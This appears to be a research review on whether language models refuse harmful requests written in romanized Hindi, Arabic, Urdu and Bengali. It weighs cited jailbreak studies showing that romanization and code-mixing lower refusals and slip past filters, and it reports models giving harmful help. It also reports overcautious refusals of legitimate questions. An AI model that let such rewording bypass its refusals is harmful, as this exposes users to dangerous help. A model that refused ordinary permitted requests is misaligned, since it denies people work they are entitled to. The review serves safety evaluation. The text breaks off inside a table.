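# Harmful Requests in Romanized Hindi, Arabic, Urdu and Bengali: Do Language Models Still Refuse?

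## Writing Hindi, Arabic, Urdu and Bengali in Latin letters, and how refusals are measured

Romanized text is written in Latin letters, in a language that normally uses another script. A language's native script is its standard writing system: Devanagari for Hindi, Bengali script for Bengali, and forms of the Arabic script for Arabic and Urdu. Speakers of all four languages often use Latin letters in text messages and on social media. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people do so in India alone, and some of what they type goes to chatbots.

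Developers train the language models behind chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as writing malware. In some tests, models have refused less often when the same request was written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script. Researchers disagree about the reason, and about whether the models then give more harmful answers or only more useless ones.

### One sentence in three spellings

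Here is "How are you?" in the four languages.

| Language | Native script | Scholarly transliteration | As people type it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | आप कैसे हैं? | āpa kaise haiṃ? | aap kaise hain? |
| Urdu | آپ کیسے ہیں؟ | āp kaise haiṉ? | aap kaise hain? |
| Bengali | আপনি কেমন আছেন? | āpani kemana āchena? | apni kemon achen? |
| Arabic | كيف حالك؟ | kayfa ḥāluka? | kif 7alak? |

Transliteration converts text from one script to another, by rule or by machine, without changing the words. Scholarly schemes add bars and dots to the Latin letters so that a trained reader can recover the original spelling. For example, the last letter of āpa stands for a vowel that a Devanagari consonant carries by default. Hindi speakers do not pronounce it in this word, and people typing casually leave it out. Similarly, in the Arabic row, ḥāluka has the ending of formal Arabic, while 7alak follows everyday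 speech.

The typed Hindi and Urdu are identical, although their native scripts share no letters. Sharma and colleagues stress that each typed sentence still has the vocabulary and grammar of its original language, not English.

The difference between scholarly and casual romanization matters when building datasets by machine. Gharami, Muhtaseem and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali*, converted 1.66 million Hindi sentences with a scholarly scheme, but found that they also needed less regular text. They had a language model write another 150,000 samples the way people type in chats, with dropped vowels, simplified consonants and irregular spellings.

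### Why the spelling varies

South Asian languages have no commonly used standard for Latin spelling like Chinese pinyin, so people write down roughly what they hear. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020), in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script*, cite one comment thread where the Hindi word for corruption, भ्रष्टाचार, appears as bhrastachar, bhrashtachar, barashtachaar and bharastachar. They also asked native speakers how they would write a given word in Latin letters, and then whether they could think of other ways. The answers averaged 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi, 3.8 for Bengali and 4.2 for Urdu.

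Regional accent accounts for some of the variation in spelling. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) gives two other causes, abbreviation and habits from early text messaging, when messages had a length limit. English loanwords such as "school" vary less, since most people know the standard spelling.

Arabizi, also called chatspeak, is informal Arabic written in Latin letters, often with digits for sounds that English lacks. It began on early phones that could not handle Arabic script properly, and people kept using it after those phones were gone. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) surveyed 189 Arabic speakers and compared how people from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia spell the same letters. They found that the use of some digits was consistent across countries, while the use of others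 varied.

| Digit | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| 2 | ء, the catch in the throat in "uh-oh"; in Egypt and Lebanon also ق |
| 3 | ع, a throat consonant with no English equivalent |
| 5 | خ, the "ch" of "loch", mainly in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia |
| 7 | ح, a strong h from the throat |
| 8 | غ, close to a French r, in Egypt, Lebanon and Tunisia; plain h in Algeria and Morocco |
| 9 | ق, a k from the back of the mouth, in Algeria, Morocco and Tunisia |

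Writers use 3 and 7 because they look like the Arabic letters they stand for. Writers also use digits as numbers. An Egyptian going to university at three in the afternoon may type "ana raye7 el gam3a el sa3a 3 el 3asr", where the 3 is a consonant three times and a number once.

Keleg and colleagues counted from 3.8 distinct Latin-letter spellings per Arabic word in Lebanon to 6.6 in Algeria. They also cite an earlier count of 69 spellings of the phrase "God willing" in Algerian comments. The variation has limits, though, since 14 of 21 Moroccan renderings of رقيق were r9i9. A reader who knows the dialect can usually identify the word, but some spellings are ambiguous out of context. For example, matar can mean "airport" or "rain".

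### Romanization, code-mixing and Hinglish

Code-mixing is the use of words from two or more languages in one message. It often occurs with romanization, but either can occur without the other. For example, "The meeting is tomorrow" can be written as "Baithak kal hai", which is romanized Hindi with no English in it. "Meeting kal hai" is both romanized and mixed. "मीटिंग कल है" is mixed but not romanized, because the whole sentence, including the English word "meeting", is in Devanagari.

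Hinglish usually means Hindi mixed with English in Latin letters, but writers also use the word for romanized Hindi with hardly any English. Banglish has the same two meanings for Bengali. This ambiguity makes studies harder to compare. English words in a request may make it easier for a model to recognize, so tests on heavily mixed Hinglish and plain romanized Hindi can give different results even though both use Latin letters.

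### How a model learns to refuse

Language models learn languages during pretraining, when developers train them to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Romanized text is scarce in such collections, partly because developers commonly use software to guess the language of each text and discard texts for which the guess is uncertain. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* that this filter is especially likely to remove romanized text, since Latin letters make languages such as Hindi and Urdu easy to confuse. Hindi is the only romanized South Asian language in mC4, a widely used web collection.

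Safety training comes later, usually after a round of training on following ordinary instructions. Developers show the model harmful requests together with the refusals they want, or pairs of answers with the better one marked, and adjust the model accordingly.

Shang, Abdine and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nile-Chat* how they trained a family of Egyptian Arabic models. They continued pretraining an existing model on Egyptian text, taught it to follow instructions, and finished with a stage that covered safety. They deliberately kept about a quarter of the data in Latin letters at every stage. Otherwise, a model can learn a fair amount of romanized Arabic or Hindi from web text but have almost none in its safety training.

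Models also split the two scripts differently. Before processing a message, a model breaks it into tokens, which are word pieces from a fixed list. Developers compile the list from sample text, so strings common in the sample get their own token and rare ones break into fragments. If the list contains little Devanagari, each of the four characters in the Hindi word कैसे ("how") may take one or more tokens. The typed form kaise might split into ka and ise, which also appear in English words, and the spelling kese would split differently. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that token lists built mainly from English can need up to 15 times as many tokens for the same content in another language.

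Some romanized words are spelled the same as English words. Hindi speakers type मैं ("I") as "main" and थे ("were") as "the", and only the surrounding words show which language the writer means.

### What can happen to a harmful request

It is tempting to score a safety test by counting refusals and treating everything else as a failure. With romanized text that goes wrong, because there are several ways of not refusing. Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi*, had two annotators go through models' answers by hand and arrived at five outcomes:

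- direct refusal, where the model declines outright
- refusal with advice, where the model warns that the act is illegal or dangerous, or turns to a safe alternative
- mere translation, where the model puts the request into English or into native script and does nothing more
- misunderstanding, where the model neither refuses nor helps because it has misread the request, for instance by writing about rain when the question concerned an airport
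- harmful help, where the model gives the user what the request asked for.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts with either kind of refusal. The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that get real help. One rate can change without the other changing. For example, suppose a researcher sends a model 100 harmful requests in native script, then the same 100 in Latin letters.

| Outcome | Native script | Romanized |
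|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 80 | 30 |
| Refusal with advice | 10 | 15 |
| Mere translation | 0 | 15 |
| Misunderstanding | 5 | 35 |
| Harmful help | 5 | 5 |

Refusals fall from 90 to 45, while harmful answers stay at 5. An accurate headline could be alarming or reassuring, depending on which of these results it reported.

A third calculation from the same numbers leaves out the translations and misunderstandings and counts only the requests that the model either refused or helped with. In native script it helped with 5 of 95, about 5%. In Latin letters it helped with 5 of 50, or 10%. So the overall harmful compliance rate can stay level even when the model is less likely to refuse the requests it understands, because it understands fewer of them. If the model later gets better at reading romanized text, harmful answers could rise. The 50 romanized requests it understood may be shorter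 or plainer than the rest, so it would be safer to compare the same 50 requests in both scripts.

### Harmless prompts and paired prompts

A high refusal rate on harmful requests is good only if the model also answers harmless ones. A model that refused every request in Latin letters would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful prompts, but it would be useless to the people who write that way. Shang and colleagues found that an early version of Nile-Chat was too cautious and often refused legitimate questions, and they ran a further round of training partly to correct this.

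Harmless prompts also test comprehension. If a model answers everyday questions well in romanized Bengali, misreading is less likely to explain how it responds to harmful ones. A low refusal rate is weak evidence about safety training if the model fails at everyday questions too.

Researchers isolate the effect of script by using paired prompts, which present the same requests in two or more written forms. Without pairing, if one set of requests came from romanized chats and another from native-script news sites, any gap in refusals could come from differences in topic, seriousness or style. Romanized prompts also have to be compared with native-script prompts in the same language. Comparing romanized Hindi with English changes both the language and the spelling, and a model may be weaker in Hindi in either script.

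People seldom write the same message in two scripts, so someone has to produce the second version of each pair, and a program is much cheaper than a person. But programs tend to spell too regularly. Benton and colleagues describe a widely used converter that romanized a given word the same way every time. They also report that a language recognition program identified 96.0% of sentences correctly when a converter of the kind used for its training data had romanized them, but only 80.4% when people had. The difference may not be the same size for refusals, but it suggests that a model could behave differently with real users than with machine-made pairs.

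### Three views

According to the coverage explanation, models learn to understand romanized requests during pretraining, but safety training includes too few examples of them for refusal to transfer fully to romanized text.

According to the comprehension explanation, models respond differently to romanized requests because they understand romanized text less well. A model that cannot understand a request has no basis for refusing it, but is also less able to help with it.

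Others think that romanization adds little danger, regardless of how it affects the refusal rate. This view concerns the size of the problem rather than its cause. It fits fairly well with the comprehension explanation, since confused answers are rarely dangerous. It fits less well with the coverage explanation, although both could be true if few answers are harmful.

If models refuse less often because their safety training doesn't cover romanized text, harmful help should increase. If they refuse less often because they understand romanized text poorly, most of the lost refusals should become misunderstandings or replies that only translate the request. For requests that a model has demonstrably understood, the coverage explanation predicts that a gap in refusals remains, while the comprehension explanation predicts that it mostly disappears.

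Some remedies can also help test which explanation is right. Adding romanized examples to safety training, without improving the model's general ability to read romanized text, should help a good deal if the problem is coverage but not much if it is comprehension. Converting a message back into native script before the model answers should help under either explanation, so it can't distinguish between them.

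## The view that safety training misses romanized text

The coverage explanation applies an older argument to romanized text. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) observed that developers pretrain a language model on a much larger and more varied body of text than they use for its safety training, so the model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover. If a harmful request arrives in a form that the model learned to read during pretraining but that was not included in safety training, the model may understand the request and answer it like any other question. Wei et al. called this mismatched generalization, because the model's ability to follow instructions extends to the unfamiliar form but its tendency to refuse does not.

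### Why better reading could make things worse

Wei and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots from early 2023. In one test, they put 32 harmful English requests into a machine encoding that nobody uses for ordinary writing, then sorted the answers by hand. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker OpenAI model, was safer on the encoded requests only because it mostly could not understand them; 91% of its answers were unclear and 3% were harmful.

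"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" concludes that larger models and more data would not fix the problem on their own, because safety training has to cover each new ability. It also argues that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a separate filter cannot flag a message it cannot read.

If romanized text works the same way, then as a model gets better at reading romanized Bengali, it should start giving harmful answers to some requests it used to misunderstand. The gap in refusals should then close only if developers add romanized examples to safety training, or if refusal starts to carry over for some other reason. The comprehension explanation predicts instead that the gap will shrink as the model gets better at reading romanized text.

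Romanization may have a smaller effect than the one Wei and colleagues found. Their encoding is very far from normal writing, whereas romanized Hindi has the same words as Hindi in Devanagari and the same letters as English, so a refusal learned in either could carry over more easily. Developers had claimed that safety training generalizes across languages, and Wei and colleagues took their own results as a reason for caution about how far it extends. They could not inspect the training data of the models they tested, so they described their evidence for the cause as indirect. Outside researchers who test commercial models on romanized text have the same problem.

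### What developers train on

The coverage explanation requires romanized text to be present in pretraining data but rare in safety training data. Web collections contain little of it, but developers can now produce more by machine. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes an October release of pretraining text in 22 Indian languages, with 2.6 trillion tokens in native scripts and 225 billion romanized tokens. Its creators translated English documents into the Indian languages, then transliterated about a tenth of the text in twelve of them. Even if the machine-made spelling is too regular, training on this text should make a model better at reading romanized Hindi, whether or not its safety training includes refusals in it.

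Public safety data is mostly in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models, counted 113 only in English, ten only in Chinese, one only in Arabic and one only in Hindi. Another 16 combined English with other languages. But these counts are weak evidence about commercial models, because most of the datasets were meant for testing, only six consisted of good conversations meant for training, and companies keep much of their own safety data private.

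In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) review 37 sets of tests and related research. They write that models learn their languages in pretraining, while developers do safety training mainly with English data. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) goes further, stating that safety training rarely occurs in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of widely used ones. As an industry body, the Forum is better placed to know than most outsiders, but it gives no figures for particular developers or for romanized text.

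Even where safety data is scarce, the failures may have another cause. Mustafa and Wu cite an earlier test in which models gave harmful answers about three times as often in languages with little digital text as in well-resourced ones. A lack of safety training in those languages would produce that result. But models are also pretrained on less text in those languages and understand them less well, which could account for at least some of the difference.

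A chatbot may also have separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. The Forum lists romanization among the techniques that can get a request past filters that match known patterns while leaving it readable to the model. It says that nobody yet knows whether weaker safety outside English comes from the models, the filters or both. The coverage argument applies to either, since a developer can also train a filter on too little romanized text. But retraining the model would not fix the filter, and the developer cannot tell from a test of the finished product which of them failed.

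### Seven models judge messages in Roman Urdu

Most of the direct evidence that supporters of the coverage explanation can cite is about whether models notice a risk. Jamil and Rafi (2026), in *Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models*, tested this with romanized Urdu, usually called Roman Urdu. They prepared 400 short messages, 100 in each of four categories: passive suicidal ideation (thoughts of not wanting to live, without a plan to act on them), psychological distress, threats or intimidation, and coercion or emotional manipulation.

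Each message exists in English, in Roman Urdu with some English words, and in Roman Urdu with almost none. Jamil and Rafi produced the messages with machine help, and three bilingual speakers checked that the versions matched and made the most irregular spellings more consistent. Jamil and Rafi then asked seven models to answer YES or NO when asked whether each message contained any safety-relevant risk.

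The measure was recall, the share of risky messages that a model flags. A recall of 0.40 means the model flagged 40% of them.

| Model | All four categories: English | Mixed | Pure Roman Urdu | Suicidal ideation: English | Mixed | Pure Roman Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
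| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.88 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest drop. Its overall recall fell from 0.40 in English to 0.17 in both mixed and pure Roman Urdu. On suicidal ideation, its recall fell from 0.81 in English to 0.30 on mixed messages and 0.53 on pure ones.

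Jamil and Rafi call a difference statistically distinguishable when the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. On suicidal ideation, six of the seven models did distinguishably worse on mixed text than on English. On pure Roman Urdu, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast clearly did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was borderline. Requiring intervals not to overlap is a strict criterion when the messages come in matched sets, and a test that used the matching might find more differences. Even so, the evidence that models do worse is considerably stronger for mixed text than for romanization alone.

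### Do the results show a gap in safety training?

Jamil and Rafi think safety training misses romanized text. Instruction-tuned models and models that reason before answering held up better, which suggests to them "alignment gaps" rather than inherent limits of the models. But a model that reasons better may also read Roman Urdu better, so the comprehension explanation predicts the same pattern. The pattern also has an exception, since GPT-4o mini held up best of all despite being smaller than GPT-4o.

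Comparing mixed and pure text is more useful. On suicidal ideation, all seven models did worse on mixed messages than on pure ones, even though the mixed messages contain more English. If the models simply failed to understand Urdu words, the extra English should have helped. The coverage explanation fits this result better, because safety training may include some Urdu and a lot of English but very few sentences that switch between them.

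Comprehension could still play a part, because the model has to work out which language each word in a mixed sentence belongs to, and this may be harder than reading a single language. The mixed and pure versions also differ in more than their English content. In a published example, the mixed message has a different sentence structure and uses a casual English verb where the pure one has an Urdu noun. Such small changes can make indirectly expressed despair sound more like ordinary boredom.

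The pattern also does not extend to all the other categories. Because every category has 100 messages, the average recall for the remaining three can be calculated from the published scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged about 13% of those messages in mixed text and 5% in pure Roman Urdu, and Grok 4.1 Fast flagged about 49% and 38%. English words seem to have helped these two models, as the comprehension explanation would predict.

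For most of the models, the loss is almost entirely in the suicidal ideation category. With that category excluded, five of the seven models stayed roughly level or improved between English and pure Roman Urdu. GPT-4o, for example, went from about 39% to 46%, and GPT-4o mini from about 64% to 75%. The other two dropped, Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 26% to 5% and Grok 4.1 Fast from about 55% to 38%.

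A general lack of Urdu in safety training would not obviously have this effect. One possible reason is that developers work especially hard on recognizing suicidal language in English, so performance can drop more in another language. That would fit the coverage explanation, but the experiment doesn't test it. Jamil and Rafi suggest that people may express indirect distress differently in Roman Urdu. Recall in the other categories was also low to begin with, partly because some messages are barely risky. For example, one message in the coercion category only reports that a person treats disagreement as unnecessary drama, and a sensible reader could answer NO.

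Three models had higher overall scores on pure Roman Urdu than on English in Jamil and Rafi's tests. GPT-4o scored 0.57 on Roman Urdu and 0.53 on English, GPT-4o mini scored 0.80 and 0.72, and Grok 4 Fast with reasoning scored 0.73 and 0.72. GPT-4o mini also scored higher on mixed text than on English. These scores contradict Jamil and Rafi's statement that recall was consistently lower in Roman Urdu across all the models.

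These higher scores may not mean better judgment, because the test had no harmless messages. GPT-4o mini might be good at detecting risk in Roman Urdu, or it might output YES more readily when a message looks unusual. Part of Claude Haiku 4.5's drop could also come from a greater tendency to output NO. Including everyday Roman Urdu messages, such as complaints about work or the weather, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

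There was no Urdu in its native script either, so a lower score could reflect a weakness in Urdu generally. For Bengali, *BanglaShield* (2026) found that models labelled 47.0% of unsafe prompts as safe in Bengali script and 63.4% when romanized.

### Hate speech in Urdu script and in Latin letters

*Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, August 2026), a study of hate speech that covers Urdu in both scripts, gives less support to the idea that Latin letters are the problem. Five models labelled social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. The study measured how often the label changed ("label instability") and the share of posts that a model flagged in English but labelled normal in the original (the "Missed-in-Urdu" rate).

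| Model | Label changed | Missed in Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe this as "not a failure of comprehension but of script-conditioned safety behaviour". Their argument is reasonable, because a model that translates a hateful post well enough to flag the translation must have understood much of the original. Jamil and Rafi had no comparable check on understanding.

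But a model asked to translate a post works through all of it before judging the English version, and may understand it better as a result, whereas a model asked to label the original replies with a single word. Labels also depend on wording. When two outside systems translated 125 of the posts, three of the models gave the two English versions the same label only 77% to 86% of the time. Some of the label changes between Urdu and English could therefore come from rephrasing alone. The English control could not detect this because it compared each post with itself, which guaranteed a result of zero.

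The figures in the table also combine scripts. Kara-Isitt and colleagues refer to "five Urdu-script datasets", but only three are in Urdu script. The fourth has 835 posts in Roman Urdu, and the fifth has 989 that mix Roman Urdu with English. Together they contain about 41% of the posts.

Every model changed its labels least often on the two datasets in Latin letters. The combined instability rates therefore understate instability for Urdu script and overstate it for Roman Urdu. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest that models may handle Roman Urdu more easily because it shares more words and tokens with English. If so, refusal learned from safety training almost entirely in English might carry over better to Roman Urdu than to Urdu script. The coverage explanation can account for that, but only if it doesn't assume that safety training misses all romanized text.

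The researchers acknowledge that the finding is tentative. The Roman Urdu posts are not the same posts as the others, and a collection with more plainly harmless messages would produce steadier labels in any script. The mixed dataset was originally about emotion, not hate speech. Steady labels may still be wrong. A model that labeled both versions of every post normal would have an instability of zero but miss all the hate speech.

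### From noticing a risk to refusing a request

Both Urdu studies measure whether models recognize risk, not whether they refuse requests. Most of Jamil and Rafi's messages contain no request. Someone who hints at suicide needs support, and a flat refusal would be a failure. Kara-Isitt and colleagues had the models moderate other people's posts. Neither experiment shows how often a model would help a user who asked for something harmful in Roman Urdu.

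A model is less likely to refuse a request it doesn't recognize as harmful, but its performance on a labelling task may not predict whether it refuses. It might miss a risk when asked for a one-word label but identify it when writing a full answer, or label a request as harmful and help anyway. *Script Gap* (2025) found a related mismatch in medical triage, where models correctly identified the symptoms in romanized messages but still assigned the wrong urgency more often than they did for messages in native script.

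For harmful answers, the closest evidence for the coverage explanation comes from code-mixing. *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on harmful questions in English and in English mixed with each of ten other languages. About 60% of each mixed question was in the other language, and GPT-4o judged the answers. Averaged over the ten languages, the share of harmful answers rose from 9% in English to 68% in mixed text for one model, from 18% to 72% for another and from 28% to 49% for the third.

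The first model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% in English to 84% in mixed German. For mixed Hindi, it rose from 5% to 74%. German is among the languages that models usually read best, so poor comprehension is an unlikely reason for the German result, and too little safety training on mixed text is a more plausible one. But German is already written in Latin letters, so if mixing has this effect in German, the Hindi result could also come from mixing rather than romanization. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of romanization.

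Banerjee and colleagues also estimated how much each word in a question influenced the answer. In one Hindi example, the word for "damage" scored 0.33, compared with 0.92 for its English equivalent. They take such drops to mean that the model no longer recognizes the harmful intent. The model may barely know the Hindi word, or it may know the word but never have learned to treat it as a warning sign. Only a retraining experiment, or a test that first confirms the model understands the word, could distinguish these explanations.

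## The view that models understand romanized text less well

The comprehension explanation attributes most of the drop in refusals to models misreading romanized requests. The evidence comes from one experiment on harmful requests in Arabic and from a larger number of tests in which models do worse on harmless text when it is romanized.

### 520 harmful requests in Arabic

In June 2024, Al Ghanim and colleagues took the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public English test set, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate them into standard Arabic. They proofread the translations and used a fixed table of equivalents to convert each one into three romanized versions: Arabizi with digits, Arabizi without digits, and a transliteration with accented letters. They sent every version to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time but are now long out of date.

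The researchers read the answers themselves because they expected an automatic check to misjudge some of them. One model answered a question about a bomb by writing about an Egyptian desert of that name. The table shows the percentage of answers with each outcome.

| Model and written form | Direct refusal | Refusal with advice | Mere translation | Misunderstanding | Harmful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
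| GPT-4, English | 99.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4, standard Arabic | 92.1 | 3.1 | 0 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, Arabizi with digits | 11.7 | 5.4 | 18.5 | 61.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4, Arabizi without digits | 13.1 | 19.2 | 11.2 | 46.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4, transliteration | 13.3 | 22.5 | 23.5 | 28.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, English | 99.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, standard Arabic | 98.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
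| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi with digits | 34.8 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 52.1 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Arabizi without digits | 45.6 | 15.2 | 1.7 | 32.9 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, transliteration | 80.2 | 10.0 | 0 | 7.1 | 2.9 |

Most of the refusals that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet lost between standard Arabic and Arabizi with digits became misunderstandings, as the comprehension explanation predicts. GPT-4's direct refusals fell from 92.1% to 11.7%, but 61.0% of its Arabizi answers were misunderstandings, and harmful answers only rose from 2.5% to 3.5%, or from 13 requests to 18. Counting both kinds of refusal, GPT-4 lost 78 percentage points, of which about 59 became misunderstandings, 18 became translations and 1 became harmful help. Claude 3 Sonnet lost 54 points, nearly 52 of which became misunderstandings.

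Claude's results in transliteration also fit this view. It misunderstood only 7% of these requests and refused 90%, so refusals mostly returned once it could read the text. However, at least 14% of those refusals cited copyright, which was irrelevant to the requests. Claude replied similarly to a transliterated request for a blog post about friendship and love. Some of its refusals may therefore have been a reaction to the unusual text, though others went on to discuss the harmful topic, which shows that Claude had understood the request.

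GPT-4's results fit this view less well. Its rate of harmful answers rose as it misunderstood less, from 3.5% in Arabizi with digits to 10.2% in Arabizi without digits and 12.1% in transliteration. Refusals with advice also became more common as it understood more, but direct refusals hardly recovered. Wei and colleagues argue that a model can learn to read a new form of text before it learns to refuse in it, which would produce this pattern.

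### The requests that GPT-4 and Claude either refused or helped with

The next table, calculated for this report from Al Ghanim and colleagues' percentages, shows the share of answers that were harmful, counting only those in which the model either refused or helped.

| Written form | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 2.6% (13 of 508) | 0.2% (1 of 517) |
| Arabizi with digits | 17% (18 of 107) | 4% (10 of 243) |
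| Arabizi without digits | 24% (53 of 221) | 7% (24 of 340) |
| Transliteration | 25% (63 of 249) | 3% (15 of 484) |

GPT-4's share of harmful answers rose six- to tenfold from its level in standard Arabic, whereas misreading alone should have left it about the same. Claude's share also rose, but from a single harmful answer, so the size of the increase means little.

The calculation compares different sets of requests, since GPT-4 refused or helped with 508 of them in standard Arabic but only 107 in Arabizi with digits. Those 107 might include the ones it would have helped with anyway. GPT-4 gave harmful help on 13 requests in standard Arabic. Even if all 13 were among the 107, its harmful share in standard Arabic on that smaller set would be at most about 14%, close to the 17% it reached in Arabizi with digits, so selection could explain most of the increase for that form. For the other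 two forms, the corresponding maximum is about 6%, while the actual shares were 24% and 25%, so selection cannot explain the increase there.

Leaving out translations may also exaggerate the result, because a model that translates a request has understood at least part of it without helping to carry it out. Counting translations as understood but harmless lowers GPT-4's shares to about 9% with digits, 19% without digits and 17% in transliteration, all still well above 2.6%.

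Refusing can take less understanding than helping, and this difference is harder to correct for. A model may refuse because it recognized one alarming word, but it usually has to understand most of a request to give useful help. The calculation therefore counts some barely understood requests among the refusals, which makes the harmful share look lower than it would be for fully understood requests.

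Partial misreading can also increase the share of harmful answers. If a model understands everything in a request except the word that makes it harmful, it may help without noticing the harm. Al Ghanim and colleagues found that models converting romanized prompts back into Arabic script sometimes produced the wrong words, and they suggest that such errors could lead to unsafe answers. Poor comprehension could then cause some of the harmful answers as well as the harmless, confused ones, which would support part of the comprehension explanation but not the idea that a model is safe because it reads badly.

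One result in the experiment is hard to explain by misreading. When the researchers replaced some letters in the 520 English requests with digits, GPT-4 misunderstood only 5 of them, but its harmful answers rose from 2 to 18. The unusual spelling seems to have weakened its refusals slightly even when it could read the text. Claude 3 Sonnet still refused more than 99% of these requests.

The misunderstanding rates for Arabizi may also overstate how often models misunderstand what people actually type. Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels, so converting it letter by letter leaves them out too. For example, the word for "pen" became 8lm. Keleg and colleagues note that people sometimes write vowels and sometimes drop them, so "my love" can be 7abibi, 7bibi or 7bbi. The conversion table also used 8 for the letter ق, but in the countries that Keleg and colleagues surveyed, people who use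 a digit for it type 9 or 2. A model that had learned these spellings from web text would read the 8 as the wrong consonant.

### Ordinary questions in Latin letters

Tests without harmful requests give clearer evidence about comprehension, because a model has no reason to refuse a school maths problem. *Sarvam-M*, a report by the Indian developer Sarvam AI on a model of the same name, compares five models on the same kind of maths problems in English, in Indian languages in native script, and in those languages romanized.

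| Model | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small (24B) | 92% | 82% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 95% | 86% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 93% | 89% | 63% |
| Sarvam-M (24B) | 94% | 92% | 82% |

The first four models could do the maths and read Indian languages, but they lost between 26 and 38 points when the problems were written in Latin letters. Sarvam-M, which is Mistral Small with further training that included romanized text, lost only 10 points. Some of this improvement may come from practice, since the training included similar maths problems in Latin letters. On a general knowledge test, Sarvam-M scored higher than Mistral Small in both scripts, but the gap between the scripts barely narrowed, from 15 points to 13.

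Results for Egyptian Arabic are worse still. Shang and colleagues gave the same multiple-choice tests in Arabic script and Latin letters to their Nile-Chat models and thirteen other open models. On one test of everyday physical knowledge, the thirteen scored between 56.5% and 66.1% in Arabic script but only 51.7% to 53.8% in Latin letters, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Nile-Chat models, which were trained on a lot of Latin-script Egyptian Arabic, scored between 65% and 68% in Latin letters. Claude had produced Latin-script text for both their training and the tests, so the Nile-Chat models may have had an advantage from being familiar with its spelling.

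Very small models sometimes understand almost nothing of romanized text. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) scores English translations from both scripts for similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. Across four sets of results, Bengali scored between 0.40 and 0.72 in native script and between 0.08 and 0.33 romanized. Urdu did about as badly. Hindi did better, and in the best case fell only from 0.76 to 0.53. The paper presents the romanized scores as proof of real understanding, which is fair for the best Hindi result but hard to accept for a Bengali score of 0.08.

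### How much better newer models read

Stronger models lose much less when text is romanized. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (Khan and Akter, 2025) tested translation of idioms such as "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth", which means "a drop in the ocean". Its benchmark has 2,000 sentences in each script. GPT-5 drafted the romanized versions, and three native speakers corrected them until they looked like natural typing. Gemini 3's translation quality fell only from 0.77 in Urdu script to 0.70 in Roman Urdu. NLLB, an older system built for translation, lost more than half its score on a different measure, from 21.1 to 9.7. Other recent results are similar, including a drop of about 3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on health questions in *Script Gap*.

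Results vary more between models in Bengali. *5-Dialects-BN* (Jawad, Jim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on informal sentences in standard Bengali and five regional dialects. The models translated each sentence into English, once from Bengali script and once from Latin letters. The researchers scored the translations out of 100 by how closely their wording matched a human translation. They also repeated the test, telling the models to work through each sentence step by step before translating it.

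| Model | Direct: native script | Direct: romanized | Step by step: native script | Step by step: romanized |
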